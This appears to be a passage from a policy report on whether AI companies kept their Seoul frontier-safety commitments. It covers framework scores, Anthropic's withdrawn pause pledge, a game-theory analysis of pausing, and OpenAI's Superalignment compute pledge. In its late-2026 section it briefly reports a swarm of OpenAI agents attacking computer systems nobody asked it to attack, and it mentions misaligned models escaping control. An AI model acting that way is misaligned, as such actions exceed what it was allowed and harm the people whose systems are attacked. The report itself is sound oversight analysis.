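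xAI had published only a draft by the Paris summit. It gave itself until 10 May 2025 to finish the framework and missed that deadline too, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. The final version came out in August, six months after the summit. xAI could argue that the draft met the original deadline, since the Seoul text asked for a published framework and did not specify a final one. It could not say this about the May deadline, which it had set for itself.

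### Mistral and the Chinese signers in 2026

Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had not published frameworks by 3 June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline. 3 June was the cutoff for evidence in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, but anyone can check whether a company has published a framework.

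Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, said in the 2024 announcement that developing robust safety measures was imperative. In 2025 he signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that companies could build it safely. Writing a framework would have been a much smaller step than accepting such a ban.

Chinese law may make Zhipu's missing framework less important for safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave Zhipu a failing grade but cautioned that Chinese companies face binding national rules, so they rely less on policies they write for themselves. Zhipu still had no safety framework in the 2026 edition, but it received a D- in that category, largely because of those rules. Zhipu was already subject to Chinese law when it signed the Seoul commitments, however, so the law does not excuse it from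 publishing. DeepSeek and Alibaba have not published frameworks either, but they never signed, so they have broken no promise.

MiniMax and 01.AI signed three days before the deadline and had not published a framework by the end of 2025. They might reasonably have needed longer than three days, but not ten months. Magic and Nvidia joined on the same day, and both had frameworks by then.

Mistral ranked last in the 2026 index, with an overall score of 0.33 out of 4.3. The company has signed the European Union's Code of Practice, so it may have given the European Commission unpublished safety documents. It could also argue that its models are not frontier models under the Seoul definition. That defence would be reasonable if Mistral had fallen behind after making its pledge, but OpenAI and Google already had stronger models when it agreed to publish a framework.

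The promise to publish is the easiest part of the Seoul commitments to check, because it specifies a document and a deadline. On a fair reading, Mistral and Zhipu broke it. The commitments set no penalty for missing the deadline and create no body to grant extensions or ask for explanations.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

A published framework can still be inadequate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025), the most detailed assessment so far, graded the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

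The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the whole process. Each criterion has a checklist. One checklist, for example, covers whether the company has stated the most risk it will accept in each area, such as a number of deaths from a biological weapon or a sum of economic damage from a cyberattack. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 25% on one it partly addresses, and 100% on one it could hardly address better. Companies score lower for writing that they "may consider" an action than for writing that they "will" take it.

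The researchers weighted the criteria within each group by how important they thought each one was, and weighted the four groups equally in the overall score. Anthropic scored 49%, 41%, 21% and 26% in the four groups, for an overall score of 34%, the highest in the study.

| Company | Governance | Reducing risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
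| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
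| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

The median was 18%. The frameworks were strongest on the procedure for deciding whether to train or release a model, where ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50%. Most explained who makes the decision and on what basis, though executives usually have the final say. OpenAI's leadership, for instance, can accept whatever risk remains after safeguards.

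The weakest areas are harder to reconcile with the Seoul promises. Every company scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could verify. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining what would count. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a particular threat, so whether the model crosses it depends partly on what other companies' models can do. Nine companies had no process for discovering kinds of risk they had not already listed. Plans for preventing loss of control over AI systems were also thin, with a median score of 6%. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

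Some of these gaps would be easy to close. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. It would score 75% on governance, against a median of 20%, because banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors that AI companies could copy. G42 already has a risk committee and promises an annual external audit. The hypothetical company would score only 39% on risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that adequate methods may not exist yet, in which case it would be unfair to blame companies for not using them.

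The researchers call their benchmark aspirational. They graded only AI companies, so Anthropic's 34% does not show how far it falls short of an established industry such as aviation or nuclear power. SaferAI, the nonprofit whose earlier ratings the study builds on, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they favoured G42.

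The choice of evidence also affects the ranking. Stelling and colleagues assessed only the frameworks and gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. A company's score in the first study can be higher or lower than its conduct would justify.

There is less evidence on whether companies follow their frameworks. For the 2026 index, Anthropic and Meta reported that most of the measures in their frameworks were fully in operation. The index described implementation at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress, two years after they signed. The institute could not verify the companies' answers, and companies that had made similar progress may have reported it differently depending on how strictly they judged themselves.

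### Frameworks that became vaguer

The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they explain why. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two frameworks and found that commitments in both had weakened without clear justification.

Google DeepMind's earlier framework set a threshold for models that substantially accelerate AI research, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress. The next version refers only to a substantial acceleration "from historical rates". An outsider could at least try to measure a doubling, but would have trouble showing that a model had crossed the new threshold. The earlier version also named three internal councils that could take part in decisions. The later one mentions only an "appropriate governance function", so an outsider cannot tell who is responsible.

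xAI's changes were more serious because of when they happened. Its draft of February 2025 included specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyberattack skills. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds. The draft had also committed xAI to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency. In the final version, xAI "may" notify law enforcement, and the promise of outside testing is gone.

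Crossing a threshold would not by itself have broken the Seoul commitments, because xAI could still release the model with adequate safeguards. xAI might also have concluded that the draft thresholds were too low. But a company that drops a limit a month after exceeding it owes the public an explanation, and the Seoul text requires one. In February 2026, when Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally, it explained its reasons at length, so it met this requirement even though it weakened a more important commitment.

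By June 2026 xAI had updated its framework again. The Future of Life Institute's panel found that it still lacked the link that the Seoul commitments were supposed to create between crossing a threshold and a decision about releasing the model.

### Late and missing system cards

Companies usually rely on system cards to keep the Seoul promise of public reporting, although the Seoul text does not mention them. In 2025, critics accused three leading developers of breaking their promises by releasing models without system cards. The companies' own words support the accusation more in some cases than in others.

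Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later Google had still not published one, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). The company had promised such reports to the White House in 2023, to the G7 later that year, and again in Seoul. It also did not answer Fortune's question about whether British or American government testers had examined the model, although it had given earlier Gemini models to the British testers.

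Google published a model card later in April. On 29 August, sixty British parliamentarians argued in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK that the release "sets a dangerous precedent". The signers included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, according to TIME. They asked Google to clarify its commitments on deployment and on working with government testers, and to publish a timeline for its safety reports (MLex, *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers*, 2025). Google DeepMind maintained that it was keeping its Seoul commitments.

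Google's best defence is that none of these promises set a deadline. But a safety report is partly meant to help people decide whether and how to use a model, and it cannot do this for people who are already using it. Google says it had finished its tests before the launch, so it had results to report. This was probably a temporary breach that ended when the model card came out. Google's failure to answer a reporter's question about government testing is weaker evidence of a breach, because under the Seoul text a company can choose where to explain the role of outsiders.

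OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying none was needed because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. The Seoul commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and OpenAI already had models that were better at difficult reasoning, so one could reasonably regret the missing card without calling it a breach. But this defence depends on OpenAI's own judgment about which of its models count, and a model that trails the frontier at mathematics can still be among the best at writing software. OpenAI had less excuse for Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. Nolan and Kahn report that its system card appeared weeks after the launch.

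xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not publish the results at the time. A model card followed in August. xAI could hardly argue that Grok 4, its most advanced model, was outside the frontier, and it had committed in its framework to sharing the results of its evaluations. This is the clearest breach of the three, though the later card partly repaired it.

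Kevin Bankston of the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology concluded from the Google case that lawmakers would have to set transparency rules if companies kept missing their commitments. California's SB 53 has since made part of the promise law, so a delay like Google's would now be illegal, but only for a model above the law's compute threshold.

Despite the law, some companies' disclosures are still much more informative than others', even when every company publishes a card. The 2026 index gave Anthropic a B+ for sharing information, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, Meta a D+ and xAI a D. Its reviewers credited Anthropic with solid tests of whether its models could do AI research on their own or scheme against their developers, and OpenAI with a broad set of evaluations and extensive outside testing. xAI had published no data on whether its models could do AI research.

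## Anthropic's pledge to pause and the argument from competition

The most demanding Seoul commitment was to stop developing a model if no safeguard could make its risks tolerable. Anthropic had made a similar promise eight months before the summit. Under such a pause pledge, a company stops training or releasing models when one reaches a threshold and adequate safeguards are not ready. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its unconditional pledge, arguing that a developer that stops alone may only let less careful rivals take the lead.

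### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic calls its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Its own models were then at level 2. A model would need level 3 safeguards if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself without human help.

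Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it became able to build models before it could meet the safety requirements for their level. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which welcomed a British government proposal for scaling policies, called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the company's own policy.

Under the policy, Anthropic would also stop training if a test gave a warning before the safeguards were ready. It would test a model each time its effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as raw computation, grew fourfold. It set the tests to give a warning with a sixfold margin. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units, for example, the warning would come at about 100. A model that showed no warning signs at 99 units would be tested again at 396, well short of 600. If a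 model had already passed the danger point, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

Anthropic had already addressed competition in a footnote, writing that "just because other language models pose a catastrophic risk" did not make it acceptable for its own models to pose one. Its stated reason was to avoid a "race to the bottom". The policy allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

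### How the promise narrowed by 2025

Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or release models without adequate safeguards but made the testing more flexible. Anthropic lengthened one testing interval from three months to six because the shorter one had forced its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic admitted some small lapses under the first version, including a round of tests finished three days late.

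In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), released two months later, made a pause a last resort. If a model needed level 3 safeguards that were not ready, the company could first use quicker substitutes that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. It would pause training only if the new model was at least as capable as one that needed level 3 security, and that security was not in place. The policy no longer included the promise about finances, and Anthropic now said it would "set expectations with internal stakeholders about the potential for such pauses".

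Version 2.2 also dropped the requirement that level 3 security protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the greater danger was large numbers of users getting around its safeguards. That reasoning is plausible for the risk of weapons misuse, but the change made the standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic first applied it.

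Another footnote in version 2.2 reversed the 2023 policy, which had required an emergency and talks with governments before any loosening. Under the footnote, it was enough that a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In that case it would admit how dangerous AI systems had become, including its own, and would press the American government to act.

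| Version | When Anthropic would pause | How rivals' conduct mattered |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever safeguards lagged behind capabilities | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.2, May 2025 | If security was not ready for a model in training | A careless rival could justify weaker safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No unconditional pledge | Delay if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or to match rivals that all have strong safeguards |

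### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Until then, the company had committed to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels, with the 2025 footnote as the only exception. The new version moved that standard into recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

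The treatment of one threshold shows how much this changed. Both versions cover a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In 2025, Anthropic required security against theft by state-level attackers before it would train or release such a model. In version 3.0, comparable security is a recommendation to the industry, and Anthropic's own plan consists mostly of work it will do rather than a result it must achieve first. It plans to complete ambitious research projects on security, log all its critical development work, examine its models' behaviour systematically and publish what it finds.

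Anthropic kept its level 3 protections against the misuse of models for chemical and biological weapons and promised to maintain or improve them. It also kept the officer responsible for the policy, the anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a roughly annual outside review of whether the company follows its own procedures.

The company added a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports. The Roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments", and the company grades its own progress. In the Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the danger from its released models and some internal ones, and explains whether the benefits justify it. An outside reviewer must examine a report and publish an opinion, but only if the report covers a model above the two-years-in-one threshold and Anthropic has removed so much from the public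 version that readers cannot judge its conclusions. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose the same risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body it consults on the policy, must approve the report.

An appendix contains what remains of the pause pledge. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, the company will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor near that level has strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will try to match it but will not necessarily delay.

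If Anthropic and two rivals were within weeks of one another and one rival was careless, neither of Anthropic's promises to delay would apply. Anthropic would not be clearly ahead, and not all its rivals would be careful. This is close to the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for rewriting the policy. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. The latest version of the policy, 3.4 of July 2026, still includes Anthropic's appendix on competitors.

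### The reasons for the change and the replies

Anthropic's main reason was that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet.

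Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the new version. It had found its thresholds harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not prove that the risk was high. Slower laboratory trials gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped. Finally, a company acting alone might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels. The research organisation RAND had concluded that the strictest of its security standards was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have made compliance easy by defining the higher levels loosely, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

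These reasons differ in strength. The limits on security are a real difficulty, although companies make pause pledges precisely for cases where a safeguard is impossible. Ambiguous tests are a weaker reason, because Anthropic had already dealt with them by applying the stricter safeguards when in doubt. Competition was not a new reason, since Anthropic had considered it in 2023 and rejected it as an excuse. By 2026, however, the company no longer expected that a model reaching a dangerous threshold would by itself persuade rivals and governments to act with it, as it had once hoped.

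Anthropic changed its policy openly, explained why, and did so before it needed to pause. As far as anyone has shown, it had not trained a model that the pledge forbade before withdrawing the pledge. But the company was getting closer to its thresholds. Two weeks earlier, it had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of a junior researcher, but admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Anthropic could have crossed that threshold without pausing if it had level 3 security and a written case that it had the risks of misaligned models under control. The next threshold required security against states, which would have been much harder to achieve.

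Anthropic had also told readers in its 2023 policy to expect mostly incremental updates. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* confirms that the commitment to pause was in every version before the third. An employee or customer who relied on that commitment had reason to be surprised by the third version.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the AI Safety Index

Other developers have made their safeguards depend on what their rivals do. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Meta's "uniquely enable" threshold has a similar effect, because Meta's model might not cross it if a rival had released an equally dangerous one.

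In its July 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers said such changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute asked Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse their changes.

The Index covers 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing. The institute's staff collected public documents and sent the companies a questionnaire, which five of the nine returned. The seven reviewers then graded the companies in each area, each deciding how much weight to give the indicators. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

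| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

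"Existential safety" covers a company's plans for keeping control of AI systems far more capable than today's. Anthropic's overall grade was C+, the same as the previous winter, so withdrawing the pledge did not lower it.

The institute has campaigned on the dangers of AI for years, and its chair, Max Tegmark, said at the launch that the companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several reviewers share that concern. Mistral objected that the method penalises developers that release their models' weights and leave safety controls to the businesses that use them. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed.

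These are good reasons to treat the letter grades as the opinion of a worried panel. They matter less for the finding on pause pledges, which readers can check against the policies, and the text of Anthropic's policy plainly supports it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, went further and said that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy permits a release that poses serious risk, but it also requires the company to argue in public that the benefits justify the risk.

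### A game between two developers

A game shows when the argument from competition works. Two developers each decide whether to pause or continue, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for the developer making the choice, including whatever it cares about besides profit.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 3 | 0 |
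| Developer continues | 2 | 1 |

Both do best if both pause. The worst outcome for either is to pause alone. Let p be the chance that the rival pauses. The developer can then expect

pausing: 3 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p

continuing: 2 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + p.

Pausing is at least as good as continuing when 3p ≥ 1 + p, or when p is at least one half. If the developer thinks there is a 70% chance that its rival will pause, it expects 2.1 from pausing and 1.7 from continuing. At 30%, it expects 0.9 from pausing and 1.3 from continuing. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side is willing to stop if it is confident enough that the other will too. Two developers that distrust each other will both continue and get 1 each, although neither wants to race.

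If racing alone is worth 4 instead of 2, perhaps because the winner could dominate a very large market, continuing is worth 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, which is always 1 more than pausing. Reassurance no longer helps, because the developer should continue even if it is certain that its rival will pause. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leads to a result that is worse for both than if both had paused.

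A binding rule can solve either version. If the law penalized any developer that continued by more than 1, pausing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. In the version where a developer that continues alone gets only 2, something weaker may be enough, such as inspectors who can show each company that the other has stopped.

In its appendix, Anthropic asks for "strong evidence" about its competitors, which suggests something nearer 90% than 50% and is more assurance than the first game requires. Anthropic could justify this if pausing alone were much worse than the table assumes. Changing that payoff from 0 to −8 raises the break-even chance to 90%. The number of rivals also matters, because if a developer has four and each independently has an 80% chance of pausing, the chance that all four pause is only about 41%.

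### Whether a lone pause makes the world less safe

The game rests on the assumption that pausing alone is the worst outcome. This is probably true for a company's profits. Anthropic's claim is about the safety of the world, so it needs a separate argument.

Suppose a rival's model has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe and Anthropic's has a 3% chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.96 × 0.97, or about 6.9%. Pausing would reduce it to 4%. The pause would make the world less safe only if it raised the rival's risk from 4% to more than 6.9%. That could happen if the rival depends on Anthropic's safety research, or if governments listen to Anthropic only while it builds leading models.

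How much the risks from different models overlap depends on the danger. A terrorist who can already get instructions for a weapon from one model gains little from a second model with the same instructions, so Anthropic's point about small increments is fairly strong here. Loss of control is different, because each misaligned model can escape or do damage on its own, and a rival's carelessness does not make Anthropic's model safer. A careless competitor is therefore a better excuse for weaker filters than for training a model that Anthropic cannot control.

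The argument also assumes that the company using it is more careful than its rivals. Every developer can believe this about itself, and if they all act on it, none of them will pause. A lone pause might also change what rivals do. It would give legislators evidence that a developer took the danger seriously enough to act against its own commercial interest, and it might persuade other companies' staff to demand the same. It might also have no effect. Nobody can measure this in advance, so both sides are hard to refute.

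In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow everyone down together.

### Duties that survive the argument

Even if the argument succeeds, it excuses a developer only from precautions that would make it fall behind its competitors. Testing a model, protecting its weights against ordinary thieves and reporting the test results rarely do that. Anthropic's promise to try to match a competitor's better safeguard, if the cost is similar, reflects this limit on the argument.

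Candour matters more when a company justifies a risk by saying that others would take it anyway, because it is asking the public to accept both the risk and its account of its rivals. Anthropic accepts this duty in Version 3.0, promising to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk. If it relies on the comparison with rivals, it must also publish what it knows about their safeguards and what it has done to encourage regulation.

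The moral theories compared earlier gave only weak support to a duty to seek regulation. The argument from competition considerably strengthens the case for that duty. A company that says it would stop if everyone else had to stop has in effect said that it wants a law binding all developers equally. If it then lobbies against such a law, people can reasonably doubt that competition was ever its reason for continuing. It can still reasonably oppose a law that is badly written or exempts its rivals. The Index urges both OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their public policy positions with their stated safety commitments.

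A company can also promise to pause if others do. In the first game such a pledge is valuable because it raises each side's estimate of p, but its value depends on its conditions. In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all three made their support conditional on companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under verifiable terms. Nobody offered to go first or said what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. A pledge doesn't commit a company to anything if its conditions can never be met. It would mean more if the company named the evidence it would accept and let an outsider judge whether that evidence existed.

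### What Anthropic did in late 2026

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack. He proposed that companies in democracies agree on common limits and that governments then seek a global agreement. He also promised that Anthropic, on its own, would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Such evaluators could supply the evidence about rivals that a conditional pledge needs, but only if the rivals admit them too.

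*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the call the same day. OpenAI also shelved a model that month over its own safety tests. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company can gain from a slowdown that keeps everyone in their current positions, which is a reason to let someone else write the terms.

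On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided that the next generation required better security and alignment than it had at the time. No incident had prompted the delay, according to the passage posted on LessWrong by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead, it would be about half the lead.

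This is close to what the 2023 policy would have required, since Anthropic stopped because its safeguards were not good enough for the next model. It stopped without any announced guarantee that its rivals would too, which suggests that competition leaves more room for a short pause by one company than the rewritten policy implies. But Anthropic itself decided when to pause and by what standard. Under the 2023 pledge, outsiders could have known in advance, at least roughly, what would make it stop and allow it to resume.

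Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. He recommended that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The mathematician Häggström (2026) argued in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 14 days is hopelessly inadequate. He compared Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the only safe course is to stop.

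The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, tried to estimate how much delay each step would cause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported the group's median estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though he thought this slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, the group estimated that it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

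Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126, because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. They used the same group's model, so their figures are not an independent check. Both delays are far shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei had said in September could greatly reduce the danger.

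Lifland's group would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. Amodei considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he wrote that if Anthropic ever stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop". The forecasts do not settle this disagreement, and they measure only some of the delay's intended benefits. Six weeks spent on better security could prevent the theft of the next model even if dangerous capabilities are delayed by only three days.

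## OpenAI's promises on safety research and release decisions

OpenAI made two safety promises in 2023. In July it pledged a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling AI much smarter than people, but people familiar with the research say it fell far short of that. In December it published the Preparedness Framework, which governs how it develops and releases dangerous models. The framework had its hardest test in the summer and autumn of 2026, when OpenAI twice paused training and shelved a model it had planned to release within weeks.

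### A fifth of the computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team hoped to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then scale it up with vast amounts of computing power, or "compute". OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

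Readers interpreted the pledge differently. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, told newsletter subscribers that the team had 20% of OpenAI's compute. The South China Morning Post wrote of 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include chips it had not yet bought. The most literal reading is that OpenAI would set aside 20% of the compute it had in July 2023 and use it over four years.

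The difference is large for a fast-growing company. Suppose OpenAI's chips could do 100 units of work a year in July 2023 and its capacity then doubled every year. Over four years, a fifth of the original chips would do 80 units of work, while a fifth of all its chips would do 300 (20 + 40 + 80 + 160). On the literal reading, OpenAI could keep its promise even as the team's share of its capacity fell to 2.5% by the fourth year.

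Half a dozen sources told Fortune that the team never received the promised compute. According to Quartz's summary of their account, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused requests for chips, and the team's compute budget never came close to 20%. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, ten months after the announcement. OpenAI then dissolved the team and folded its work into wider research (Goldman, 2024, citing Bloomberg).

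Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities" until they reached a "breaking point", according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. He also said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a remark that Fortune (2024) repeated in August when it reported more departures. Palazzolo's *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name* reports that Leike complained of too few resources and too little say over the company's work. Sam Altman, the chief executive, thanked him for his contributions and did not contest the complaint. OpenAI did not immediately answer Quartz's request for comment.

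Fortune's sources were anonymous, and people close to a research team usually want more chips for it. OpenAI could also argue that it has until July 2027 and that alignment research elsewhere in the company counts. But OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, which makes that defence hard to accept without figures.

To check the promise, an outsider would need to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, how much it had since given to the research, and which projects it counted. ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' published policies, notes that OpenAI's pledge does not define how to measure compute or provide for verification. The public learned of the apparent breach only because people who knew the team's work talked to reporters. OpenAI could have given an outside accountant the baseline and let the accountant publish the percentage each year. Competitors would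 have learned little from that figure about how much compute OpenAI had.

### How the Preparedness Framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, is easier to check because releases are public. It deals with "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That threshold is far higher than the one SB 53 sets for a catastrophe.

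OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. A model rated High in one of them significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model rated Critical creates an unprecedented danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards even while developing it.

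In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. If a model is Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 framework describes safeguards for High models in some detail but does not define a Critical standard.

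Before a release, staff test the model and report on its abilities and, where needed, its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews the reports and can recommend release, more testing or stronger protections. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without them, since the framework gives the group no power to "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision.

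The group therefore has no veto. It may still influence decisions, because OpenAI must document the group's reasoning, and a chief executive who ignores a written warning takes a personal risk. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasons for major releases, but not the group's recommendation, so outsiders may never learn if the chief executive overrules the group.

### Revisions from 2025 to late 2026

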